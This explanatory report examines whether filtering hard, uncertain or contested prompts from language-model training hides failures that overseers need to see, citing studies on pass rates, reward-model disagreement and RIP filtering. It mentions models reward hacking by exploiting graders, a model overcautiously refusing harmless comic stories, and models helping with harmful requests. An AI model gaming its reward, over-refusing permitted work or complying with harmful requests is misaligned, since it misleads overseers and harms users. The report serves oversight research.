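# Does filtering out hard or contested training prompts hide the failures overseers most need to see?

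## What prompt filtering is and what oversight needs from failures

Prompt filtering is a step in training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A prompt is the text a model receives, such as a question, an instruction or a programming task. Developers collect thousands of prompts, have the model respond to them, score the responses and use the scores to adjust the model. A prompt filter is a rule that removes whole prompts from this training set, usually because they are too hard for the model, their scores look unreliable, or human raters disagree about them.

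Models trained on filtered prompts often do better on standard tests, so filtering has become routine. But models are also likely to fail on hard, vague and disputed requests in ways overseers should know about. Whether filters remove those requests along with low-quality ones depends a good deal on how the training works.

### Training on feedback

A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model at this stage, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and plant breeders' rights. Training on feedback is a large part of how such a model becomes useful to people.

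The procedure is a loop. The model writes several responses to a prompt, called rollouts, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. A grader gives each rollout a numerical reward, and the training software changes the model slightly to make high-reward responses more likely. The adjusted model then takes the next batch of prompts. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to make this loop more efficient, lists the usual sources of reward: human judges, reward models and, where the task allows, automatic checkers. A reward model is a second model that has learned from human comparisons to predict which response people would prefer. An automatic checker runs the code or compares the answer with a key.

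Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best-known form of preference training. Each training item consists of a prompt and two responses, one of them marked better. The older approach fits a reward model to such pairs and then runs the loop above against it. DPO skips both the separate reward model and the sampling. It raises the probability of the response marked better relative to the other, and it measures the change against a frozen copy of the starting model to keep the new model close to it. Lambert explains that the update is strongest on pairs where the model's current ranking disagrees with the label. This is sensible when the label is right, but when the label is wrong and the model had ranked the pair correctly, the mislabeled pair has extra influence on training.

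Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits tasks whose answers a program can check. One of Lambert's examples asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The checker extracts the final number from the response and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. The model makes several attempts at each problem, training makes the successful ones more likely, and the cycle repeats over the same problems, sometimes hundreds of times. The widely used group-based versions compare each attempt with the others at the same prompt, so the model learns nothing from a prompt if all the attempts pass or all fail. These are called zero-variance prompts, and they are common. A model that solves a problem nine times out of ten will get eight attempts out of eight right about 43% of the time.

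### Where the filter sits and why developers want one

Developers can filter prompts before or during training. Lambert reports that many developers sample something like 16 responses to every prompt before training and keep only the prompts that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. This share of accepted attempts is the prompt's pass rate. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) describes a recipe that filters at both stages. For one model, it keeps prompts solved between one and six times in eight, and later filters the remaining data again with half-trained versions of the model. In preference training, the developer can score a batch of responses and use the scores to judge the prompt.

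The most obvious reason to filter prompts is to save compute. Generating rollouts takes roughly 70% to over 90% of the time in a training step in the measurements Gholipour and colleagues collected, and 49% to 58% in their own. Sixteen identical failures take as much compute to generate as sixteen informative attempts.

A second motive for filtering is to remove wrong labels. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes the cleaning of two public collections of response pairs meant to teach models to be safe. In one collection, the response marked as better was itself unsafe in 82.2% of pairs, because the raters had picked the safer of two responses even when neither was safe. The rejected response was safe in only 2.1% of pairs, so both responses were unsafe in about 80%. Training on pairs whose preferred response is unsafe would teach a model to help with harmful requests,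 and cleaning left only 11.8% of the pairs from the two collections combined. The removed pairs shouldn't be used as training targets, but a safety team would want to see the requests for which both responses were unsafe.

Some rewards can't be trusted whatever the model does. A practicing physician who reviewed exam questions for *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests for language models, found items that referred to a missing electrocardiogram or summary. Training on such questions would reward a model for guessing what the missing electrocardiogram shows. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a training pipeline for models that use tools, removes ambiguous and conflicting grading criteria to prevent reward hacking, in which a model collects reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading. It also discards tasks on which the software environment crashed. It samples evenly across pass rates from 0% to 80%,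 so it excludes the easiest tasks but keeps those the model never solved.

A filter's discard set is the set of prompts it removes. It can include both a garbled exam question and a request that reliably draws out harmful advice, with nothing in the filter's output to distinguish them.

Filtering removes a prompt from training, whereas ordering (a curriculum) saves harder prompts for later, when the model is readier to learn from them. Researchers also use "filtering" loosely for methods that skip a prompt for now and check it again later, or that only give it fewer rollouts. Gholipour and colleagues single out permanent removal as the troublesome kind because if the model later gets worse at a removed prompt, the training run cannot detect it.

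### The failures that overseers most need to see

Oversight is how people and tools look for, judge and correct a model's bad behaviour. They can check only part of what the model does. If a model misspells a word in one response out of fifty, users complain and the next round of training fixes it. Overseers have to look for the failures that are serious, rare and missed by the automatic grader.

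Even large tests can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a test of a million, but it will occur regularly in use. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite a figure of more than 40 million people asking ChatGPT health questions each day. At one question each, that would mean about four such failures a day. Random variation in a model's responses also makes failures harder to find. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents evidence that a seemingly safe model can have a small chance of responding harmfully to a given prompt, so a tester who tries the prompt once or even ten times will probably see no harmful response.

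Coverage is how fully a training or test set represents the range of situations that arise in use. An edge case is a situation that is uncommon or lies on the border between requests that call for different responses. Good behaviour on ordinary requests is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour on edge cases. Even a very large set can cover edge cases poorly.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue that most safety tests before release have too little coverage. They took real conversations with an older model, cut them off after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. This gave useful forecasts of how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release, but some forecasts were wrong. For "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, the forecast was 1.7 cases per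 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, so a representative sample of prompts does not guarantee that a failure will show.

A grader that checks only the final answer gives full reward to a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) used another model, Claude, to check the reasoning in 2,000 responses from a mathematics model, and 26.28% of the correct responses contained flawed steps. In one example, the task is to find a counterfeit coin with a balance scale. The response begins by weighing coins of 1 and 2 grams against coins of 3 and 5 grams, which could never balance, but still reaches the correct number of weighings. Reward models that score each step help, but on difficult problems they often misjudge responses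 of a kind that was rare in their training data. Ye and colleagues use such a model to remove bad responses but do not filter the prompts.

Their finding matters for prompt filters because a pass-rate filter relies only on the checker's results. If all of a model's attempts at a problem pass, several of them through bad reasoning, the filter will count the prompt as mastered and drop it. Dropping easy prompts, like dropping hard ones, can therefore remove failures from the training set.

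### An infected foot

*Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) gives a clear and a vague version of an everyday medical question. The clear version describes a 60-year-old diabetic man with a foot ulcer, fever and chills. In the vague version, meant to resemble what real users type, the user asks for the next best step for a man who has an infected foot wound and feels unwell. This leaves out the details that make the case a possible emergency. A good response asks about them, or says which signs mean that he should go to hospital now.

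If the vague prompt were used in training, three of eight rollouts might ask about diabetes and fever, one might send the man to an emergency department, and four might advise him to clean the wound and wait. A reward model may score these far apart, and may even rate the confident advice on wound care above a response that asks questions. Two doctors might disagree about them. Each of these signals would lead some filter to remove the prompt. Removing it would be reasonable, but the training set would lose a prompt on which half the responses could have led to the man losing his foot.

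HealthBench is a test of health conversations that physicians helped to write and grade, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the cases that more than one of them graded. Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the reasons and found that doctors disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% where it was clear. They disagreed on only 13.4% of cases where medicine has no settled answer. Of the seven types of case, doctors disagreed most on those about seeking context (30.0%) and referring emergencies (25.8%). A filter that removed disputed prompts would therefore remove a larger share of those where the right response is to ask for more information or send someone to hospital. It would also remove many others, since doctors disagreed on 19.2% of cases even in the least disputed type. Missing information accounts for only about 3% of the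 variation in disagreement, and most of the variation is still unexplained.

Average scores also hide these cases. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), the leading models of the time had doubled their average HealthBench score within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower, and they remained unreliable in emergencies and when context was missing. Later models are much stronger, but an average can still hide their failures. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) argues more generally that common evaluation practices obscure rare behaviour, which makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for rare failures with serious consequences. Exposing such failures requires purpose-built tests. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) describes two, with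 1,034 diagnosis cases and 487 questions about safe diets, in which the model can get the facts it needs only by asking a clarifying question.

### Three claims

The suspicion that filtering hides failures is really three claims:

1. Filtering raises measured scores.
2. Filtering narrows coverage of edge cases.
3. The narrowing goes unnoticed.

Either of the first two claims can be true without the other. A filter that removes only questions with missing images may raise scores without losing useful coverage, while a poorly designed one may remove edge cases without raising scores. The third claim assumes the second is true, but it concerns what developers do. If they save the discarded prompts and test the finished model on them, they have still narrowed the training, but they know what the model lost as a result.

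One experiment bears on all three claims. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, filtered 20,000 prompts from real chatbot users down to 4,538, judging each prompt by the rewards and lengths of the responses to it. A model trained on the smaller set won 57.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval2, a test of how well models follow instructions, compared with 48.4% without the filter, which supports the first claim. The share of unsafe prompts, meaning those that a strong model declined to answer at least once, fell from 12.27% to 0.00%, so the second claim holds for one important kind of request. The experiment leaves the third claim open, because the main tests all measured general instruction-following and Yu and colleagues left safety evaluation to future work. They suggest that the filtered model might even be safer, which is possible, but their experiment could not have shown whether it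 had become more dangerous.

*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) gives a more direct reason to take the third claim seriously. Across five baseline runs with different random seeds, a difficulty test flagged 404 of 1,023 training prompts at least once but only 218 every time, so the choice of which prompts to discard was partly luck. In 25 further training runs using five different removal rules, average accuracy on held-out problems did not necessarily change much. Anyone watching that average would have had little idea which prompts were gone. For mathematics problems, the missing prompts may well not have mattered. But a harmful filter would produce the same flat average if the test contained few edge cases, and the only way to distinguish the two cases is to test the model on the discarded prompts.

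## How a prompt gets labelled hard, uncertain or contested

A developer who leaves "uncertain" prompts out of a training set may be using any of four measurements: how often the model succeeds at a prompt, how widely the rewards for its responses vary, how much several reward models disagree about those rewards, or how much human raters disagree. The four are easy to confuse because each gives a prompt a single number. But they often rank prompts differently, so a filter based on one can remove prompts that a filter based on another would keep.

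### The four measurements

Pass rate measures how hard a prompt is for a particular model. If the grader accepts K of N rollouts, the estimated pass rate is

p̂ = K / N

A prompt's true pass rate, p, is the share of attempts the grader would accept if the model made an unlimited number of them. A typical difficulty filter labels a prompt hard when its estimated p is at or below a cutoff, such as 0.1. Reward models give scores instead of verdicts, so "hard" has to be defined differently for them. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the average reward of the sampled responses, so a hard prompt is one where the model's responses tend to score low.

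Reward spread measures how much the responses to one prompt differ. The reward gap uses only the two extremes, while the variance uses all n rewards:

gap = highest reward − lowest reward

variance = Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² / (n − 1)

Here rᵢ is the reward for response i and r̄ is the average reward. With pass-or-fail grading, the true variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model passes. It is largest when the model passes half the time and zero when it always passes or always fails. With a reward model, the average reward doesn't determine the variance, since eight responses can be equally good or equally bad.

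Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, use a variant designed for DPO. For each pair of responses, they convert the difference in reward into a probability that people would prefer the first, then take the variance of those probabilities over all pairs. They prove that the size of a prompt's DPO update cannot exceed a constant times the cube root of this variance. A prompt whose responses are all about equally good can therefore change the model very little.

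A wide spread can also come from a grading mistake. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, give the example of a prompt that asks for a brief, practical tip. A concise response gets a reward of 8.0, and a long one full of buzzwords gets 20.0. A developer who saw only the gap couldn't distinguish this prompt from one where one response really is much better.

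Disagreement among reward models is meant to catch such mistakes. The developer trains M reward models, which differ in their random starting points or their training data, and has each of them score the same response. The usual measure is the standard deviation of the scores:

u = √( Σ (rₘ − r̄)² / (M − 1) )

In this formula, rₘ is the score from reward model m. The formula measures one response, so labelling a whole prompt takes a further step, such as averaging over responses. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) measure the prompt directly in *AERO*, a method for training with fewer labels. They sample 20 responses, note which one each of 20 reward models scores highest, and compute the vote entropy, −Σ vⱼ ln vⱼ, where vⱼ is the share of reward models that put response j first. The entropy is zero when all the models pick the same response and rises as their choices spread out. To avoid needing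 several models, Pan and colleagues train one to predict a range for each reward and use half the width of the range as the uncertainty. They give uncertain responses less weight in training and delete no prompts.

Human disagreement is simplest to measure when several people compare the same two responses. If a share q prefers the first, the chance that two randomly chosen raters disagree is 2q(1 − q), which runs from zero for a unanimous vote to one half for an even split. For a whole dataset, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, two public collections of human preferences. It counts 39% and 24% of the pairs as contested, respectively, after setting aside those where every rater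 saw a tie or only a slight difference. The original public version of HelpSteer2 left out examples with high disagreement, so measurements from that version would underestimate disagreement.

### Four invented prompts

Suppose a developer takes all four measurements on the invented prompts below. The model attempts each one eight times. The multiplication is graded against an answer key and the rest against a written rubric. Five reward models score every response from 0 to 10. The gap is calculated from their average score, and the next column gives the standard deviation of the five scores for each response, averaged over the eight responses. Ten qualified raters then compare two of the responses.

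| Prompt | Attempts accepted | Reward gap | Reward-model disagreement | Raters' split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard proof: a difficult lemma about prime numbers | 1 of 8 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 9–1 |
| Vague request: "Make my speech better" | 6 of 8 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 5–5 |
| Borderline safety request: "How do I open a locked filing cabinet without the key?" | 4 of 8 | 8.0 | 1.7 | 7–3 |
| Wrong answer key: "What is 17 × 24?" (key says 418) | 0 of 8 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 10–0 |

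Each of the four measurements ranks a different prompt highest. The multiplication has the lowest pass rate, although the model gave the right answer, 408, seven times out of eight. The filing cabinet prompt has the widest reward gap, because the model explained what to do in half its responses and refused in the other half. The reward models disagree most about the proof, which they can't check, and the raters disagree most about the speech.

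A filter that keeps pass rates between 20% and 80% would remove the proof and multiplication prompts. A filter against wide reward gaps would remove the filing cabinet prompt first, and one against human disagreement would remove the speech prompt first. Only the multiplication prompt has an error that someone should correct, a wrong answer key, yet it scores as the clearest prompt in the table on two of the four measurements. The pass-rate filter removes it as "too hard", so nobody learns of the error.

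Wrong answer keys are common in at least one kind of training data. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examines SWE-Gym, a collection of software tasks in which automated tests decide whether the model's fix is correct. A task that the model never solved was more likely than not to have a test that rejects correct fixes, so a pass rate of zero in SWE-Gym is weak evidence that a task is hard.

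A pass-rate filter also leaves the more harmful errors in place. A flawed test that the model never passes has no effect on training, but one that it sometimes passes rewards some correct fixes and penalizes others. When the researchers disabled the faulty checks in 20 tasks that did affect training and reran the tests, 30% of the attempts that had earned no reward passed.

### Filters that pull in opposite directions

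The R.I.P filter removes prompts with wide reward gaps. Guo and colleagues do nearly the reverse and keep the prompts with the highest preference variance. On UltraFeedback, a popular collection of prompts and rated responses, training on the top 10% gave better results than training on the full set. Their example of a low-variance prompt is "Are you an AI assistant?", which gets similar responses. Their high-variance example is "How to hack a computer?", where responses range from harmful help to proper refusal. A filter against wide gaps would probably discard that prompt, while their method would prioritize it.

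Both approaches improved results on AlpacaEval2. This may be partly because the two measurements differ at the extremes. A reward difference of 5 implies a 99.3% chance that people prefer the better response, so increasing the difference to 10 doubles the reward gap but adds almost nothing to preference variance. But if a developer reports only that "high-variance prompts were filtered", readers can't tell whether the developer trained the model on those prompts or excluded them.

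The word "disagreement" is no clearer. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), it means that the model's sampled answers to the same example do not all match. Of 677 examples, 61 met that description, and training on those 61 alone worked about as well as conventional supervised training on the full dataset. In the same study, 76 examples were labelled hard, and removing them consistently helped. Both the examples kept for disagreement and those removed as hard could include posts that moderators most need to get right.

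Some selection happens before anyone measures individual prompts. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, excludes a whole collection, HelpSteer3, partly because its reward model had difficulty scoring the prompts reliably. It also treats prompts about following instructions and using tools as unsuitable for this stage of training, because the reward model could not reliably assess complex constraints. Such choices can remove far more prompts than a filter applied to individual prompts, and they leave no list of discarded prompts to examine later.

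### Doubt that more data would remove

Statisticians separate epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain. The reward models in the table may score the proof differently because their training included few proofs, and more labelled examples could bring their scores closer. The raters' even split over the speech is aleatoric, because a thousand more raters would give a more exact figure, perhaps 52% to 48%, but would not remove the split.

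A standard formula separates the two for a pair of responses. Let pₘ be the probability that reward model m gives to people preferring the first response, and p̄ the average over all the reward models. The entropy H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is largest, about 0.69, when p is one half. Then:

epistemic part = H(p̄) − average of H(pₘ)

Suppose four reward models each give a probability of 0.5. The total uncertainty is 0.69, the average uncertainty within the models is also 0.69, and the epistemic part is zero. If instead two models give 0.95 and two give 0.05, the total is still 0.69, but the average uncertainty within the models is only 0.20, which leaves 0.49 as the epistemic part. The average prediction is 0.5 in both cases, so a developer who looked only at the average prediction could not tell them apart.

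Singhal and colleagues treat the two kinds of doubt differently. Their method sends prompts with high vote entropy for labelling, because those labels are worth paying for. It discards pairs on which the average entropy within the reward models exceeds 0.6, which happens when they put the probability that one response is preferred between 29% and 71%. The filter removed about 5.5% of the training pairs, and a prompt drops out of the round if it has no usable pair left. But the cutoff is broad. If the reward models predicted people's votes accurately, it would exclude a pair on which people split 65% to 35%.

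The split also depends on assumptions about where the disagreement comes from. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring reward uncertainty, adopts the common assumption that each response has one fixed true reward and that all the randomness lies in the raters' choices. On that assumption any doubt about the reward itself is epistemic. Other researchers let the reward vary from person to person. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, write the share of people who prefer the first response as

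Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

where r is the average value people place on a response, s is how much that value varies between them, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They prove that votes between pairs of responses cannot determine r and s separately. A 69% vote fits an average difference of 1 with a combined spread of 2, and it fits a difference of 0.5 with a spread of 1 equally well. Their remedy is to collect two further judgments on some responses, namely whether each is above a low standard of quality and whether it is above a high one.

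Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, tested whether the spread among five reward models captures either kind of doubt. They first reversed a growing share of the preference labels used in training. A good measure of doubt should rise until half the labels are reversed and then fall, because beyond that point most labels agree on the reversed preference. They also tested the reward models on unfamiliar material, including mathematics, legal questions and Japanese text. The spread did poorly on both tests. Their own method did well on both, so someone else should repeat the comparison, but the result is a reason not to assume that disagreement among reward models identifies the prompts where labels would help.

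### How repeatable the "hard" label is

Pass rate looks like the most objective of the four measurements, but developers estimate it from a handful of attempts. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* asks how far the resulting labels can be trusted. Its 1,023 prompts came from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and the model was a very small one, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The researchers set the cutoff at a pass rate of 0.1 and compared the sets of hard prompts from two evaluations by their Jaccard similarity:

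J = number of prompts in both sets / number of prompts in at least one set

With 8 rollouts per prompt, the two evaluations are expected to agree on 63% of the prompts that at least one of them labels hard, so more than a third of those prompts get the label from only one evaluation. With 16 rollouts, the expected agreement is 73%.

With 8 rollouts and a cutoff of 0.1, a prompt is labelled hard only if every attempt fails, because one success already gives a pass rate of 0.125. A prompt that the model solves 20% of the time will still be labelled hard in 17% of evaluations, and one that it solves only 5% of the time will not be labelled hard in 34% of them.

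Agreement rises slowly with more rollouts. Reaching 0.80 takes about 40 rollouts per prompt and reaching 0.90 takes a projected 242, while Lambert describes about 16 as common. These figures come from a statistical model of how pass rates are distributed. The researchers fitted it to no more than 128 rollouts, so they advise against acting on the 242 without measuring it. Within that range, the predictions they fixed in advance were close to the results. They predicted agreement of 0.81 at 40 rollouts and 0.84 at 64, then measured 0.85 and 0.87.

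Most of the instability came from random variation in sampling. When the researchers evaluated one model twice with 32 rollouts, the two sets had a similarity of 0.80. Sets from separately trained copies had a similarity of 0.75, so about four fifths of the disagreement between training runs appeared without any difference in training.

The rule for combining runs made an even larger difference. An earlier study had described some prompts as "unlearnable" because the model solved them occasionally but hardly improved. It identified them by taking prompts with low pass rates and excluding those that never earned a reward. The researchers applied versions of this rule to 292 prompts with low pass rates. Excluding a prompt if it went unrewarded in any of five runs left 74 prompts, while excluding it only if it went unrewarded in all five left 228. Using a single run left 145 to 150, depending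 on the run. The model could still solve many of the prompts excluded for earning no reward. When it later had 128 attempts at each of 218 such prompts, it solved 116 at least once. The model also improved on the "unlearnable" prompts during training, at roughly a third of the rate for the learnable ones.

Requiring several evaluations to agree before discarding a prompt uses rollouts less efficiently than pooling them into one estimate. Pooling 128 rollouts gave a similarity of 0.88 between repeated evaluations, while splitting them into four groups of 32 and requiring all four to label the prompt hard gave 0.79.

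The exact numbers come from one small model and one set of problems, and they depend on how many prompts lie near the cutoff. A check on a larger model from another family, Llama-3.2-3B, gave similar agreement at 16 rollouts, about 0.7. The difficulty would remain for much stronger models, because it comes from estimating a small probability with few attempts. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) calls a problem unsolvable for a model if 64 attempts all fail, which applied to 147 of 2,000 competition problems for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. A problem with a true pass rate of 1% would still be labelled unsolvable 53% of the time. This error hardly matters for training efficiency, since such a problem would almost never produce a success, but it matters for oversight because the model can still succeed about once in a hundred attempts.

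### What disagreement among reward models reveals

Reward-model disagreement is noisy too. In a short theoretical paper, *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) calculate that a variance estimated from five reward models has a relative error of about 71%. By the same formula, √(2/(M − 1)) for M reward models, reducing the error to 10% would take 201 models. They add that the variance is useful only if it tracks gaps in what the reward models have learned. No method has solved this problem. *RewardUQ* compared four ways of measuring reward uncertainty and found that none was consistently best. The ranking changed with the reward model's size, training data and starting model.

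The noise varies by subject. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) describes ten reward models trained under identical conditions and compared on four kinds of test prompt. The median variance in the score of the better response ranged from 3.81 for ordinary chat to 5.14 for safety. Some of this variance may be harmless, because a reward model that scores everything two points higher adds to it without changing which response wins. But a filter that applied a single variance cutoff to these raw scores would tend to remove a larger share of safety prompts than chat prompts.

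How well disagreement between reward models identifies bad responses depends on where the responses come from. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained two reward models on preferences generated by a third, "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgment. On ordinary responses, the correlation between the two models' disagreement and the gold score was −0.05, close to zero. They then trained a language model to write responses that one reward model would score high and the other low. On those responses, the correlation was −0.70, meaning that responses with more disagreement tended to get lower gold scores.

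Disagreement can therefore help to catch a model that is exploiting its reward model, which is what Bukharin and colleagues intended it for. But a filter applied before training mostly handles ordinary responses, and for those, disagreement was almost unrelated to quality. It might still show which rewards are wrong, because a reward model can misjudge good responses as well as bad ones, but the experiment did not test this. Low disagreement does not guarantee a correct label. When Singhal and colleagues checked 6,381 pairs from prompts on which their reward models mostly agreed, the label matched that of a separate, trusted reward model only 76.4% of the time.

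Agreement among models also doesn't mean that people agree. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compared disagreement among eight image classifiers with disagreement among human labellers and found a correlation of only 0.315. All eight classifiers agreed on 83.5% of the images, but people's views of those images ranged from unanimous to deeply divided. Language may differ from images, but Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in reward models, which score contested pairs of responses about as decisively as pairs people agree on. A developer who wants to know which prompts are contested has to ask several people about each one.

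## Filtering prompts by reward score in preference training

Preference training usually has no answer key, so a filter has to rely on the rewards a prompt's responses receive. RIP (Rejecting Instruction Preferences) is the most useful example because Yu and colleagues published both the test results and an analysis of the prompts they removed.

### How RIP chooses prompts

RIP rests on two guesses. Unclear prompts should draw poor responses, and since the model has to guess what the user wants, those responses should also vary a lot in quality. A developer can check for both signs without reading the prompt. The main experiment went as follows:

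1. Yu and colleagues took 20,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between real users and a chatbot, and had Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct write 64 responses to each.
2. A reward model called ArmoRM scored every response.
3. For each prompt, they paired the response with the highest reward and the response with the lowest.
4. They kept the prompt only if the worst response had a reward of at least 0.126 and a length of at least 1,878 (apparently in characters, so about 300 words), and if the reward gap was below about 0.042.
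5. They trained the model on the remaining pairs with DPO.

Each cutoff is the median for the 20,000 prompts, so any one alone would remove half. Of these prompts, 4,538 passed all three cutoffs, compared with about 2,500 if the three measures were unrelated, because the measures are correlated.

RIP judges a prompt by the worst of 64 responses, which makes it very sensitive to rare failures. If a model gives a harmful response to a prompt 2% of the time, there is a 73% chance that at least one of the 64 responses will be harmful. If the reward model gives that response a low score, RIP discards the prompt. Few safety tests try a prompt 64 times, so RIP may catch rare failures that they miss, but it then discards the prompts that produced them.

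### What the filter did for test scores

The three tests below use language models to judge responses to open-ended requests. The AlpacaEval2 figures are win rates adjusted for response length.

| Model and training set | Prompts | AlpacaEval2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no filter | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| 8B, worst response's reward and length only | 6,762 | 57.1 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
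| 8B, all three cutoffs | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |
| 70B, no filter | 40,000 | 54.3 | 70.5 | 55.3 |
| 70B, all three cutoffs | 17,725 | 67.7 | 82.9 | 58.8 |

These are large gains, and two tests by Yu and colleagues showed that the choice of training prompts mattered. A smaller set was not enough by itself, since the AlpacaEval2 score fell to 45.5 when a much larger language model picked out 4,299 useful-looking prompts. Yu and colleagues also tested whether the fault lay in pairing the best response with the very worst. They kept every prompt and took the weaker response from the bottom quarter instead, but the score was 48.2, about the same as before.

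Adding the reward-gap cutoff to the other two raised the adjusted AlpacaEval2 score by only 0.7 points and the WildBench score by only 0.1. On HelpSteer2, where people had rated the responses, the best version of RIP used no reward. It kept only prompts whose worse response had a length of at least 1,303, and the AlpacaEval2 score rose from 25.2 to 34.6. In practice, RIP mostly filters out prompts that sometimes get a short or low-scoring response.

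The 70B model gained more from filtering than the 8B model, even though Yu and colleagues reused the cutoffs they had found for the 8B model. Those cutoffs kept 44% of the prompts for the 70B model and 23% for the 8B model. A stronger model's worst response is usually better, and the 70B model had fewer chances to produce a bad one, with 32 responses per prompt instead of 64.

### What RIP removed

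Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each prompt for usefulness and try to answer it three times. They classed a prompt as unsafe if GPT-4 refused even once on safety grounds.

| Filter | Low-quality prompts | Unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.59% | 12.27% |
| Reward gap | 26.50% | 8.07% |
| Worst response's length | 14.45% | 0.02% |
| Worst response's reward | 7.89% | 0.04% |
| All three | 0.00% | 0.00% |

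RIP removed all of the about 2,450 unsafe prompts in the unfiltered set. Yu and colleagues explain that refusals are typically short and get low rewards. This also explains why the reward gap performed weakly. If a model refuses a request 64 times out of 64, the reward model scores all the responses about equally low, so the gap is narrow and the prompt passes that test, but it fails the other two. The filing cabinet prompt from the previous section, which the model refused half the time, would probably fail all three.

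The filter removed these prompts because the model had refused them, and for many of them refusing was right. The 12.27% also includes borderline requests, some of which deserve a helpful response, because one refusal in three tries was enough for a prompt to be counted. Both kinds of prompt are useful for teaching a model which requests to refuse, and the filtered set contains neither.

Much of the rest of the discard set was junk. One cluster of 804 prompts consisted of scraps of movie script without instructions, and another of 279 consisted mostly of story excerpts. A model would probably learn little from either. But another 646 prompts asked for a very short reply to a chat message, and the filter removed them largely because the replies were short. Requiring the worst response to have at least 300 words will remove nearly any prompt whose proper answer is a sentence, including one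 where the proper answer is to call an ambulance. A further 466 prompts mostly asked for comic stories about fictional characters, such as one about the ogre Shrek bathing in a swamp. Yu and colleagues attribute the low scores to the model's reluctance to write these stories, and if they are right, the filter hid a case of a model being overcautious.

The gap cutoff removed 140 coding prompts, including bare snippets and vague requests to improve a program. One was a request to improve some "emergency shutdown code". Yu and colleagues acknowledge that prompts with wide gaps are not necessarily low in quality.

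At least about 43% of the prompts RIP discarded were decent by GPT-4's judgment. It discarded 15,462 of the original 20,000 prompts. GPT-4 had rated about 6,320 of the 20,000 as low in quality and declined about 2,450 as unsafe. Even if those groups did not overlap and RIP discarded every prompt in them, about 6,700 of the discarded prompts were in neither group.

### Whether the model became less safe

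These results show a large loss of coverage in the training data, but not that the filtered model is more dangerous. Yu and colleagues ran no safety tests on the finished model.

There is a decent argument for their hope that filtering might improve safety. The reward in their experiments had no explicit safety component, and refusals tended to score low. If a model refuses a harmful request 60 times and complies 4 times, the response with the highest reward may well be one of the four. DPO would then train the model to comply, unless the filter had removed the prompt. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* gives an example from a publicly available safety dataset. The prompt asks how to hide a license plate to take free gas. The response marked better asks about the plate, apparently to help, and the one marked worse asks whether anything would actually help. The paper treats the label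 as inverted because the preferred response goes along with the theft.

The opposing argument is that preference training wears away refusals unless something preserves them. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) taught a one-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests, then trained it with DPO on 60,000 ordinary pairs from UltraFeedback. Its average refusal rate across three tests fell by 32.2 percentage points. The drop ranged from 11.7 points on blunt requests for harm to 51.9 points on XSTest, whose unsafe prompts have harmless lookalikes. The refusal rate of a second version, which was also trained on safety-related text late in pretraining, fell by 24.0 points, although the two versions had scored within about a point of each other on refusals, general ability and instruction following before DPO.

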